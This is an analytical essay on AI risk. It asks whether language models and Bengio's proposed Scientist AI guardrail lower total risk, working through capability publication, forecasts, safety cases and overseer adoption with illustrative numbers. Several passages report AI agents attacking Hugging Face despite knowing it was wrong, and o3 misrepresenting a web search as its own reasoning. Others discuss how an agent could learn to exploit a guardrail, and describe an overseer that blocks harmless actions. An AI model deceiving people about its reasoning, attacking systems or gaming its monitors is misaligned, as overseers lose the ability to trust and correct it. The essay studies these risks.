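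- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which concerns human rights, reports that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Opus 4.8 slightly worsened the average harm score.

These comparisons can't show how much capability a particular safety method adds, because the models differ in many other ways. To find that out, researchers need to test the same model with and without the method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest.

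### Whether to publish what AI can do

A paper describing what existing systems can do raises a different question from one explaining how to build better ones. In his 2023 defence of language-model agents, Christiano wanted evaluators to share test tasks, results and accounts of what agents did well or badly, even if this revealed small improvements in the agents' design.

He thought developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions. They may protect the weights poorly, or wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments without good information may respond too late. A clear public record would also make reckless policies harder to defend.

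Christiano accepted that such information could attract investment and help researchers improve their systems. But he thought outsiders would learn more from it than people already building language models, who knew most of it from experience. Those developers were also spending so heavily that further enthusiasm would add less and less. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5–10 times as large as the downsides.

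He didn't derive the ratio from data, and he said his post wasn't a complete or convincing case. He had also helped start the evaluation project whose work he was defending, though he said he had supported it because he already held these views. If his guess is roughly right, the conclusion holds, because publication would do harm only if he were wrong by a factor of five or more.

His treatment of outsiders seems to me the main weakness. Outsiders include officials who might regulate AI, but also investors and companies that might enter the race. An evaluation that alarms a government could also persuade an investor that agents are nearly ready to sell. If the effect on investors turns out to be larger, nobody can withdraw the information.

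Christiano's ratio also shouldn't be applied to publishing a new paradigm's training methods. Governments can learn nearly as much from a test result as developers can, but a training method is useful mainly to people who can train models. A laboratory could publish evidence of danger in full while sharing methods more selectively.

### How many developers would cancel the benefit

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the leading laboratory replaces a system that carries a 5% risk with a safer one that carries 1%, which removes 4 percentage points of risk. It publishes the method, and several less careful developers use the gain in capability but skip the safety work. Their systems are weaker than the leader's, so each carried only a 2% risk before. Publication raises the risk from each to 3%.

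If risks are small enough to add, the break-even number of such developers is

(5 − 1) / (3 − 2) = 4.

With four of them, the benefit disappears. If failures are independent, total risk falls from 10.6% to 9.6% with three, stays at about 12.4% with four, and rises from 14.1% to 15.0% with five.

| Change to the example (illustrative) | Break-even number of less careful developers |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
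| Publication leads another 5% developer to adopt the full method | 8 |
| Some safety travels, so their risk rises only to 2.4% | 10 |
| They would have found the method themselves four months later, and the risks cover one year | 12 |
| They are newcomers at 3% who would otherwise have built nothing | 1.3 |

The bottom row has the lowest number because a newcomer adds its whole risk to the total, not just an increase in an existing risk. Two newcomers would be enough to raise the total. If the method's built-in safety instead lowered each copier's risk below 2%, every copier would reduce the total, and there would be no break-even number.

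The answer is different if failures are fully shared, because total risk then equals the risk from the most dangerous developer. Total risk falls from 5% to 3% however many developers copy the method, but if even one copier's risk rises above 5%, total risk does too.

Adopting the safer system and publishing it are separate decisions. If the laboratory would switch anyway, its own 4-point reduction doesn't count in favour of publication. In the original example, publication then lowers total risk only if it helps fewer than four less careful developers for each additional 5% developer it persuades to switch. At four, it breaks even.

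## A worked account of language models

Language models are a seemingly safer paradigm that has already taken over the field. They may also have brought powerful AI years closer. To judge whether they lowered total risk, we need to know how much safer they are than what people would otherwise have built, and how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of them.

### Ord's comparison

In February 2024, Ord compared language models with the game-playing agents that had led the field five years earlier. Two of his points in favour of language models were that they aren't inherently agents and that they learn a great deal about human values from text. He thought the first point might give people new options. Laboratories could build a general AI that wasn't an agent and use it to make agents safer, or governments could outlaw advanced agents while people still benefited from other advanced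 systems.

Ord also conjectured that the range of human ability is special to a language model, because the model learns from text people wrote. Training on this text pulls the model rapidly up towards human ability, but it may then level off. A new kind of training might take it further, perhaps at a slower pace. Ord was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had predicted that AI would pass through the human range very quickly because nothing about that range is special to a machine.

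On the other side, capabilities had improved very fast. Training also needed so much computing power that laboratories that had been fairly academic and cautious came to depend on large companies, which wanted products quickly and more control over the research. The race then spread to these companies. In 2023 Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to challenge Google's search business, with a chatbot that threatened revenge on a journalist for a negative story. Google responded by merging its two AI laboratories and concentrating on language models it could put straight into products.

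Ord concluded that the shift to language models had "quite mixed effects". He counted the racing as bad and governments' new interest in AI risk as good, and saw no clear increase or decrease in the overall risk from AI.

He has returned to the subject twice. 80,000 Hours asked him in 2025 whether his old estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century had gone up or down, and he wasn't sure. He called the models' imitation of human values and their lack of agency by default "real gifts", but said his 2024 talk had been the "high water mark" of these changes, because developers had since moved back towards reinforcement learning and agents.

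In July 2026 Ord added another advantage, language models' readable reasoning, which he believes earlier thinkers would have found miraculous (Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026). He also worried that faster progress would leave people less prepared at each level of capability.

### Whether the safety advantages have lasted

The option of building general AI without agents is mostly gone, at least commercially. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, dates the change to late 2025, when programmers found they could leave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to work alone on substantial projects. AI companies had made coding agents their first priority because programmers' time is expensive, a computer can check whether code works, and better coding agents speed up the companies' own research.

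The models' knowledge of human values has lasted better. Researchers used to fear that AI would lack it. In the July interview, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recalls that Yudkowsky imagined a program that might not understand English when it began to improve itself. Its makers would have had to specify everything people care about before they started it, with no way to correct a mistake later. A developer can now ask a model whether an action would upset anyone and usually get a sensible answer.

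It is less clear whether this knowledge guides what the models do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could explain why the attack was wrong, but most carried on. Ord gave 80,000 Hours a milder example from OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o3. The company showed the model solving a picture puzzle that asks what comes after 1, 3, 5, 2 and 4. The numbers are positions on a car's gear stick, so the answer is R, for reverse. Ord noticed that the model had searched the web for the puzzle partway through its reasoning and found a page with the answer. It then wrote as though it had just thought of cars itself. The search was visible, but a reader who trusted the model's account of its thinking would have been misled.

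Other researchers agree with Ord that readable reasoning was good luck. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that ten years ago researchers expected agents to come from networks whose reasoning nobody could read. Overseers would have seen the agents' behaviour but not their goals or plans. "But we were lucky," he says. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, told Wiblin that the situation is "so convenient" but also "very fragile".

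Ord wants companies and researchers to treat work that makes reasoning unreadable as deeply wrong, much as biologists treat human cloning. In July he thought laboratories already seemed reluctant to give up readability. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor, so this reluctance may be weaker than he hoped.

Researchers also can't directly compare the intrinsic risk of language models and game-playing agents at equal capability, because nobody has built a game-playing agent with the general abilities of a 2026 language model. Language models have advantages the older agents lacked, but the size of the difference in risk is a judgement.

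### Whether progress slowed near human level

Ord's conjecture about speed was about half right. He told 80,000 Hours that larger initial training runs seemed to bring much smaller gains after GPT-4. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 about ten times as much computing power as GPT-4, but announced the model quietly and soon said it would withdraw it. Ord acknowledged that some people found GPT-4.5 impressive and that such gains are hard to measure.

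Developers then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and overall progress got faster. According to Wiblin, scores on Epoch AI's capability index have risen two to three times as fast since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, although other ways of analysing the data show a smaller speed-up. METR measures how long a software task takes a human when the best models can complete it half the time. That length used to double every seven months, but since mid-2024 it has doubled every four. So language models needed a new kind of training to keep improving quickly, as Ord suspected, but it didn't slow their progress.

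Language models have gone beyond what people had managed in some work whose results can be checked. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. Few mathematicians had tried to disprove it because most thought it was true, and the proof used a technique from a distant branch of mathematics.

Models did much worse at jobs with vague goals and slow feedback. Wiblin gives several results from the first half of 2026:

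- In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models ended with about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier. The test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000.
- An AI manager ran a real café in Stockholm. It hired staff and dealt with Swedish officials, but the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.
- On a test made up of month-long office projects, the leading model met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks.

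These results don't show progress slowing near human level, because the models hadn't yet reached it. The models were also improving quickly, as the vending-machine scores show, and developers have released stronger ones since July. Wiblin's main complaint is that no existing test can measure whether the gap between how well models do tidy work and messy work is closing.

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects AI to move fairly quickly from expert level to beyond the best humans. He argues that AI has already crossed a larger gap, from below a child's level to an expert's, and that chess and Go programs went from expert level to beyond the best humans in a few years. But those Go programs learned from play, not only from human examples, so they are better evidence of what reinforcement learning can do than of what language models can learn from text. Alexander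 accepts that shortages of computing power or limits of the paradigm could make this take longer.

If models had levelled off near human ability, researchers would have had years to study them before anything more capable appeared. Ord still thinks language models make self-improvement somewhat safer than in Yudkowsky's picture, because AI takes over research gradually and the people who remain involved can notice and correct problems. But a misaligned model could pass its aims on to the models it helps to build, and a sudden leap could skip the smaller accidents that governments learn from. Ord cites a rough guess by his colleague Tom Davidson that self-improvement might compress five years of progress into one before it levels off.

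The evidence for such a leap was weak in July. On Anthropic's internal index, Claude Mythos Preview made about six months' progress in three. Progress then returned to its earlier rate, even though Anthropic's staff were using the model in their research. Wiblin thinks the model's large size could explain the jump but warns against reading much into two data points. Amodei's September account of faster progress suggests that progress did not stay at the earlier rate.

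### Money and racing

AI companies now depend less on a few corporate partners and more on their customers. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by May 2026, and its gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% in a year. Revenue this large can pay for some of the research that outside investors used to fund. But it doesn't obviously make a company more cautious, because customers want more capable agents.

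The income also intensifies the race. Wiblin estimates that the largest technology companies will invest around $600 billion in AI in 2026, which makes sense only if AI revenue keeps growing very fast. OpenAI's pauses in the autumn show that companies sometimes resist commercial pressure. But Ord was right to expect that language models would turn a race between laboratories into one between some of the largest companies in the world.

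### How forecasts moved

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive have changed a great deal since language models became the dominant approach to AI. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord cites a graph from the prediction site Metaculus in which the average time remaining fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period. Five years of that drop came from time passing, so the expected date moved about 40 years earlier.

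AI researchers changed their minds too, though less dramatically. AI Impacts surveyed thousands of them in 2022 and again in 2023, asking when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The time they expected this to take fell by about 30% in one year. Individual answers still varied widely, and the combined forecasts ranged from years to centuries.

Since then forecasts have moved in both directions. In January 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company was confident it knew how to build general AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*. By October many people had become pessimistic. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later he tried the new coding agents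 and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

Some of the best-known forecasters' estimates have also moved closer together. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do nearly all remote work was once 2027. He has since moved his forecast later, and Ord gives Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work as 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has moved his forecast earlier since 2023, but his median for fully automating remote work is still 2045. Ord's median for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that doubles the pace of scientific progress, is 2038. His 80% range is 3 to 100 years.

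### Why a changed forecast is not an effect

The 40-year change on Metaculus is not necessarily time that language models took away. If it were, and each of those years would have removed 5% of the remaining risk, losing all of them would multiply the risk by almost eight, and hardly any safety advantage could make up for that.

But a forecast can change even if nothing has changed the date it predicts. Ord makes this distinction about climate change in his 2024 talk. Governments and companies caused the risk to fall by cutting emissions. Scientists also concluded that extreme warming from a given amount of carbon was less likely than they had feared, which was evidence that the danger had been smaller all along.

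Language models gave forecasters evidence of the same kind. Suppose forecasters thought there was a 20% chance that general AI was fairly easy and would arrive in 2035 by one route or another, and an 80% chance that it was hard and would take until 2085. Their average arrival date was 2075. Then language models did surprisingly well, and the forecasters raised the chance that general AI was easy to 80%. Their average date moved 30 years earlier, to 2045, even though language models in this example had no effect on when general AI would arrive.

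Mood also matters, because attitudes to AI have swung up and down since 2021 somewhat independently of the technology, as Wiblin points out. Karpathy changed his mind within two months, but general AI can't have moved many years closer in that time.

The reverse mistake is also possible. If forecasters had expected from the start that language models would succeed, their forecasts wouldn't have changed when the models succeeded, however much they had sped things up.

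There are good reasons to think language models brought general AI closer. Their sales pay for chips and researchers, and coding agents do some of the work of building the next models. To estimate how much closer, forecasters would have to use everything they know today to give two arrival dates for general AI, one for the actual world and one for a world in which language models had never worked well. The difference between those dates is the number of lost years.

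### Whether language models replaced reinforcement learning

Whether language models have replaced reinforcement learning as the main route to general AI depends on the year. In 2023 they seemed to have done so. By 2026 reinforcement learning was again producing many of the most impressive gains, but it was being applied to language models.

The older agents' main weakness was that they were narrow. DeepMind's AlphaZero could play chess, Go and shogi, but no games that involved chance or hidden information. DeepMind's Atari project produced a separate agent for each of about 50 video games, because skill at one game helped little with the others. Ord guesses that language models are thousands of times more general than AlphaZero. Language models supplied the broad knowledge that reinforcement learning had lacked, so developers could train one system to act across many kinds of work.

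This can make the displacement ratio negative. Suppose, for illustration, that without language models the field would have run 10 units of agents trained by reinforcement learning. By 2023, language models have added 40 units of chatbot use and cut agent use to 2 units, so the ratio is (10 − 2)/40, or 0.2. By 2026, chatbot use has reached 100 units, but language models have also made agents so useful that developers run 30 units of them. The ratio is now (10 − 30)/100, or −0.2. An analyst who stopped counting in 2023 would have concluded that language models reduce the use of agents, and would have missed the later rise above the original 10 units.

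An agent built on a language model may still be safer than one trained from scratch. If each new agent carried 60% of the risk of an old one, 30 new agents would carry as much risk as 18 old ones. That is less risk than 30 old agents would carry, but more than the 10 in the baseline.

### What might have come instead

In one possible baseline, researchers keep working on game-playing agents and eventually make them general. Because those agents were narrow, this would probably have taken much longer, perhaps a decade or more. The resulting systems would have been agents from the start, with little understanding of human values. They also might not have stayed near human level for long, since self-play had already taken such programs far beyond human ability at Go. Compared with this baseline, language models look much safer, but they also look to have brought general AI many years closer.

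A different route, such as a general method whose reasoning nobody could read, might instead have arrived at about the same time. No years would then be lost, so language models would lower total risk if they were safer at all. But a rival route would also have needed enormous amounts of money and computing power. Language models attracted much of the present investment by becoming useful products early, and it isn't clear that another approach would have done the same.

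The rival might also have been another developer's language model. Ord told 80,000 Hours that nobody steered the field towards language models for the sake of safety, and that they were the easiest way forward. If one laboratory had refused to build them, another would probably have built them before long. One person's decision in 2018 to promote language models may therefore have barely changed total risk in either direction, even if the paradigm as a whole changed it a lot.

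In the last baseline, nothing else works for decades, so progress stalls. Language models then look much worse, because without them the world would have had far longer to prepare. Their safety advantage is hardest to estimate here, because the alternative is an unknown paradigm from the 2040s or later, which researchers might have had time to design more carefully. But the longer wait would also have exposed the world to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

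Even in the actual world, we don't yet know when general AI will arrive. Ord thinks that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, further conceptual breakthroughs may be needed. If so, language models may have brought general AI forward by less than today's forecasts suggest, because the missing ideas might have arrived at about the same time without them.

### Putting numbers on the cases

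This table combines the safety advantage with the lost years. The risk ratio is total risk with language models divided by total risk in the baseline, assuming powerful AI arrives on the same date in both. The ratio covers everything people build from language models, including agents. The last three columns multiply it by the effect of earlier arrival, using the formula from the section on timing, where g is the share of the remaining risk that each year of preparation removes. All the inputs are illustrative.

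| Case | Risk ratio | Years lost | Result at g = 2% | Result at g = 5% | Result at g = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large safety advantage, little time lost | 0.4 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Moderate advantage over game-playing agents that arrive a decade later | 0.6 | 10 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| Small advantage, long stall avoided | 0.9 | 20 | 1.35 | 2.51 | 7.40 |
| Another route at the same time | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

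A result below 1 means language models lower total risk. At g = 5%, they almost halve it in the first row, leave it unchanged in the second and multiply it by about 2.5 in the third. The high figures apply only if the baseline risk is small.

None of the people below has proposed these inputs, but their views make some rows more plausible than others.

Korbak's remark about luck fits the top row, as does Ord's 2025 reference to "real gifts". Someone who holds this view thinks unreadable agents were the likely alternative and would have been much more dangerous. To choose this row, they must also think those agents were only about five years behind, which neither Korbak nor Ord claims.

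The second row is closest to Ord's verdict in 2024. In that row, the safety benefit and the loss of time happen to cancel at g = 5%.

People who think the safety advantage won't last would lean towards the third row. Bengio blames the agents' misbehaviour on how companies now train their models, and Habryka correctly predicted more training on outcomes. In an interview with Reed in June 2026, the founder of Resolution, a new safety nonprofit, said he expects a crucial "phase shift" as models surpass human intelligence. If he is right, the fairly benign behaviour of models so far may be weak evidence of how the systems that matter most will behave. But a small safety advantage accounts for only the 0.9. To arrive at the 20 lost years, one must also believe that no other route would have worked soon.

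The fourth row suits someone who thinks computing power was becoming cheap enough for several approaches to succeed at about the same time.

The choice of g matters as much as the choice of row. Amodei thinks safety researchers could learn little from the AI systems of 2023, and they could presumably have learned even less from game-playing agents. If researchers would have spent most of the lost years on such systems, a g of 2% may be more accurate than 5%. At 2%, language models lower total risk in the second row. A g of 10% would make more sense if the extra years had come when AI was already powerful and many people were working on its safety.

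An analyst who can't choose between the rows shouldn't average their results. At g = 5% the first three average 1.34, which suggests that language models raised total risk by about a third. But if total risk with language models is 10% in all three cases, the baseline risks are 19.3%, 10.0% and 4.0%, which average 11.1%, so language models lowered the risk slightly. If the baseline risk is 10% in every case instead, the risk with language models averages 13.4%. It is safer to estimate both risks for each case and then average each risk across the cases.

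### Gains in awareness and governance

The table leaves out one of the main benefits on Ord's list. Because anyone could try ChatGPT, it made advances in AI obvious to the public and politicians, as earlier research had not. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, publicly expressed deep concern about what they had helped create. They then joined other prominent figures in calling the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority. That autumn President Biden signed an executive order on the safety of the most advanced systems, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.

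Language models probably caused much of this. AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had also attracted public interest, but according to Ord it led to little government action. The US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China don't belong on the list, however, because they were introduced in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

To include awareness in the second row, suppose it raises g from 5% to 8% for the ten years before powerful AI arrives, while the baseline stays at 5%. Total risk then falls to 0.73 of the baseline instead of staying level. The gain would be larger if governments used the attention to pass binding rules for companies, but the White House accord of 2026 is voluntary. Concern has at least spread inside the industry, where more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement asking for an international effort to manage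 the speed of development.

The publicity that alerted governments also showed investors and rival companies how much money they could make. If the extra racing raised total risk by about 38%, it would cancel the gain from awareness in this example. Game-playing agents would probably have led to less awareness and less racing, because governments had less reason to worry about them and companies had less to sell.

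## A worked account of Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a deliberate attempt to steer the field towards a safer kind of AI, whereas nobody steered it towards language models for their safety. The proposed system would estimate what is true without trying to bring anything about. Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a research tool and as a check on AI agents that other people build anyway. Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop it. No full-scale version exists yet, so most of the estimates have to rest on LawZero's plans and on a mathematical safety case it released in July 2026.

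### How the predictor would work

Scientist AI is meant to avoid training models to imitate people or seek rewards, which Bengio blames for agents' misbehaviour. It would learn from much the same text as an ordinary language model, but software would first label most of that text as a record of what somebody said, with the source and date. The software would label only a small part as fact, such as checked mathematical proofs, the outputs of computer programs and scientific measurements.

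The predictor then searches for the underlying facts that best explain these records. If someone claims that the Earth is flat, training makes the predictor assign a probability to the claim itself and to other explanations for the statement, such as the speaker belonging to a group with false beliefs. People can later ask it how likely a statement is to be true, rather than how likely a person is to say it. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining the system's starting assumptions with all its data.

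The most important rule is that developers may score the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data, never on what happens after somebody uses its answers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier researchers had imagined training such an "oracle" by rewarding good predictions of the future. That would reward it for making the world easier to predict, for instance by killing everyone. He compares his predictor to a climate model, whose forecasts don't depend on what people will do with them.

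Separate code, which people can inspect, would handle any actions and use the predictor as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the code would have the predictor estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase exceeded a limit that people had set, the code would withhold the answer.

### What the safety case claims to prove

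Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that works towards a harmful goal of its own. They consider harms that take many coordinated errors, such as an escape from human oversight. To bring one about, the predictor would have to misjudge the danger again and again, always in the direction that helps the same plan. Their argument has five main conditions:

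- Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers.
- Dangerous predictors are rare among predictors of similar accuracy.
- Training doesn't greatly increase the dangerous share.
- Nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions.
- The guardrail would be good enough if the predictor's answers were ideal.

The central theorem sorts predictors into bands according to how far they are from the ideal. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the most by which training can multiply that share. At every point in training, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is then at most

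C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000 (illustrative numbers), the chance is at most one in a million. With the same C and an R of one in a thousand, the limit is 100%, which is uninformative because no probability can be higher.

To suggest how small R could be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require it to misjudge 100 critical moments in each conversation, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 1 in 10^20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure would be far too low if the errors had a common cause. If one predictor in a million misunderstood a whole category of harm, it could make all 10,000 errors, and R would be at least one in a million.

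The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in its conditions. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in the training favours harm, but they acknowledge that nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among equally accurate ones. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim by finding none.

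To meet the guardrail condition, designers would also have to show that the combined risk of the approved answers stays acceptable. Suppose the code approves 100 answers, each of which raises the odds of a harm by 1%. Together they could raise the odds by a factor of 2.7.

The case covers only hidden goals in the predictor. It leaves out errors that involve no deception, deliberate misuse, interactions between predictors, and agents that people build on top of the predictor. Bengio has described his aim as roughly 99.999% safety, but he meant safety from deceptive behaviour. An analyst who entered 0.001% as the system's intrinsic risk would therefore omit most of the ways it could contribute to a catastrophe.

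### What remains untested

Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling software must do but don't provide a finished method. Their accuracy claims hold in the limit of enough data and computing power. They also assume that a system that learns what a fact is from proofs and programs can apply the idea to politics or psychology, where it has almost no confirmed facts. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, could imagine this working well or "completely falling apart". Bengio expects that if it fails, the predictor will be uncertain, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1.

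LawZero plans to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to continue training larger existing models with the new objective (fine-tuning), which is cheaper than training from scratch, and measure whether deception falls as the training goes on.

The second experiment already has a measurement problem. Bengio says that the benchmark scores of most open-weight models drop after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests. A before-and-after comparison would therefore exaggerate the alignment tax. LawZero could correct for this by giving a second copy of the model the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning.

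The mathematical guarantee also doesn't apply to fine-tuned models, because it requires training from scratch. Bengio thinks a fine-tuned model would probably be fine anyway, but the safety case likely won't cover the first versions to reach customers.

### Replacing agents or overseeing them

Scientist AI could lower total risk by replacing agents. When Germany's digital minister announced funding for LawZero, he called Scientist AI an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents". But a predictor that only answers questions does a different job from an agent, so by the rough rule from past substitutions, its displacement ratio would be between −0.1 and 0.1.

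Suppose the predictor is very safe, with a risk of 0.05% per unit of activity compared with 5% for an agent (illustrative numbers). It then needs a displacement ratio of only 0.01 to break even. At a ratio of 0.05, each new unit lowers total risk by 0.2 percentage points, but 100 units would remove only five units of agent activity. The main objection to a safe system that is too weak or too passive to affect other developers is that it can leave nearly all of the danger in place, even if it is almost harmless itself.

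As an overseer, Scientist AI would instead check the actions that agents propose and block those it judged too harmful. Developers can keep their agents, so the displacement ratio can be zero. If a developer's risk is r and the overseer removes a share s of it, the risk falls by s × r. This works only if developers adopt the overseer, it is capable enough to recognise harm, and it costs little enough that they keep using it.

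The share s should count only the improvement over what developers would have used otherwise. OpenAI already monitors external use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, and other monitors will improve too. LawZero's co-president, Sam Ramadori, accepts that this could make its product unnecessary. In *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026), he says the staff would celebrate if other models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's.

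Many safety researchers prefer to improve existing systems. Wiblin summarised their reasoning with an example in which fixing the worst practices cuts the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%. A perfect new paradigm could then remove only the remaining 10 percentage points, a quarter as much. Bengio answered that people should pursue both, and that developing Scientist AI would cost a fraction of what companies spend. An overseer is compatible with both approaches, since developers can attach it to the systems they already have.

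### How capable the overseer must be

Bengio thinks an agent could defeat a less intelligent guardrail by finding a loophole in it. He also says a guardrail needs less computing power than a general system because it specialises in predicting harm. Both could be true, but a guardrail that can oversee today's agents may be inadequate for next year's.

LawZero's quickest option is to fine-tune an open-weight model, and in 2026 those models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Wiblin thought even a weaker overseer could help because it would be independent. He compared this with Anthropic's decision, as he understood it, to have its Mythos model monitor itself. A separately trained system is less likely to share the agent's faults or cover for it.

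However, Bengio expects trouble for an independent guardrail if a company trains an agent by reinforcement learning and the agent learns how the guardrail responds. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. An agent that considers a thousand such plans has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes, if the errors are independent. Bengio calls a completely adversarial contest "hopeless" for the guardrail. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit places where the guardrail is unsure. LawZero can't do this for agents that other companies have already trained, so the version that is easiest to adopt, a guardrail added to an existing agent, offers the least protection against a very capable agent.

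An overseer can also fail by being too cautious. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, one of which is harmful. An overseer that wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless actions would interrupt about 100 of them, and might stop the harmful one. Customers would complain, and the developer could respond by raising the limit on acceptable risk. Bengio regards that limit as society's choice, but under competition the company running the agents may set it.

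### Cost and funding

Bengio doesn't expect training a Scientist AI to cost much more than training an ordinary model of the same size, because it would use the same kinds of neural network and the same raw data. He expects it to be more capable, since it would reason in explicit steps and look for causes that hold in new situations. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, companies would presumably have invested more in the idea. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that the companies were preoccupied with small changes to their current methods. As with process supervision, the claim of a negative alignment tax should be treated as provisional until someone else has measured it at scale.

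Bengio agreed with Wiblin's rough estimate that adding an overseer would double a developer's computing cost, because the developer has to build two models. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, doubling the cost puts the developer 3.6 months behind. The true cost could be much lower. A company that already uses a full-size language model as a monitor has already paid for a second model, so it could replace the monitor with the overseer for little extra. If five developers shared the cost of training one overseer, each would spend 20% more, equivalent to a delay of about one month, plus the cost of running it.

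The first Scientist AI still needs funding. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy, and that training a full-scale model from scratch would need billions. Canada and Germany committed more on 16 September 2026. The widely reported $300 million is in Canadian dollars and is a maximum, according to LawZero (2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives the split as CAD 150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. In October, Bengio (2026) put the total at more than $200 million in the open letter "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", which is consistent with these figures if he meant US dollars. He added that LawZero has a plan to secure billions more.

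The money will pay for researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada. It should be enough for the proof of concept that Bengio wants to show companies, but it is too little to build a model that matches the leading ones, on which the largest technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Whether companies would adopt it

In July LawZero had about 40 staff and had not settled on a product. Its vice-president Catherine Saine told Patriquin that its immediate goal was to build a guardrail for existing models, perhaps with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. She thought a completely new model might follow.

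Bengio also puts the guardrail first, because companies can add it without overhauling their systems. He says competition makes it hard for them to give a different method even their attention. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind if the idea failed, whereas a company already losing might gamble on it. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named a company likely to do so.

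The reasons that leading companies give for staying at the frontier also favour the overseer. In his open letter, Bengio describes two of these reasons and rejects both. One is that China must not be first to build AI that improves itself. The other is each American company's belief that only it would deploy such AI morally. A company that believes these reasons will not give up its agents for a predictor that can't do the same work, but it could accept an overseer and stay in the race if the overseer didn't slow it down much.

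LawZero's plans for sharing would help adoption, but other developers could take the useful parts and leave out the safety constraints. Bengio intends to release the software that labels the training data. If labelled data does improve reasoning, a rival could train a model on it to get that improvement, then apply ordinary reinforcement learning without the rule against rewarding consequences. LawZero also expects Scientist AI to speed up research in many fields. If AI development is among them, powerful AI could arrive sooner. The governments funding the work have a commercial interest in that progress as well as an interest in safety.

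### Turning the predictor into an agent

People would almost certainly turn the predictor into an agent, because LawZero itself plans to. A user could ask the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then carry out the one with the highest probability. Wiblin recalled that critics once treated this as a flaw in the proposal. Bengio now presents it as the next stage of the research, in which the system would also estimate the chance that each action meets a safety goal.

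Bengio says the same kind of mathematics can show that such an agent is safe, and that the predictor and the agent would share one neural network. The July safety case doesn't include that result. A developer might also drop the safety goal or remove the guardrail altogether, and Bengio accepts that a malicious person could remove the guardrail.

The relevant risk for the replacement route is therefore the agent's, not the predictor's. If the predictor has a risk of 0.05% but half of its use soon consists of agents with a 3% risk (illustrative numbers), the average risk is about 1.5%. Against rival agents at 5%, the break-even displacement ratio rises from 0.01 to about 0.3. Building an agent may still be the better choice, because it could displace far more of its rivals than a predictor could, but the case for building it would have to rest on evidence about the agent.

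### Three developers adopt an overseer

In the earlier example, five independent developers each carry a 5% risk, for a total of 22.6%. If three of them adopt an overseer that halves the risk from each unit of agent activity, total risk falls to 1 − 0.975³ × 0.95², or 16.4%. All the agents remain, so the displacement ratio is zero.

| Illustrative case | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts the overseer | 22.6% |
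| Three adopt it | 16.4% |
| All five adopt it | 11.9% |
| Three adopt it, but it removes only a tenth of their risk | 21.4% |
| Three adopt it and run 50% more agents | 19.5% |
| Three adopt it and run twice as many agents | 22.5% |
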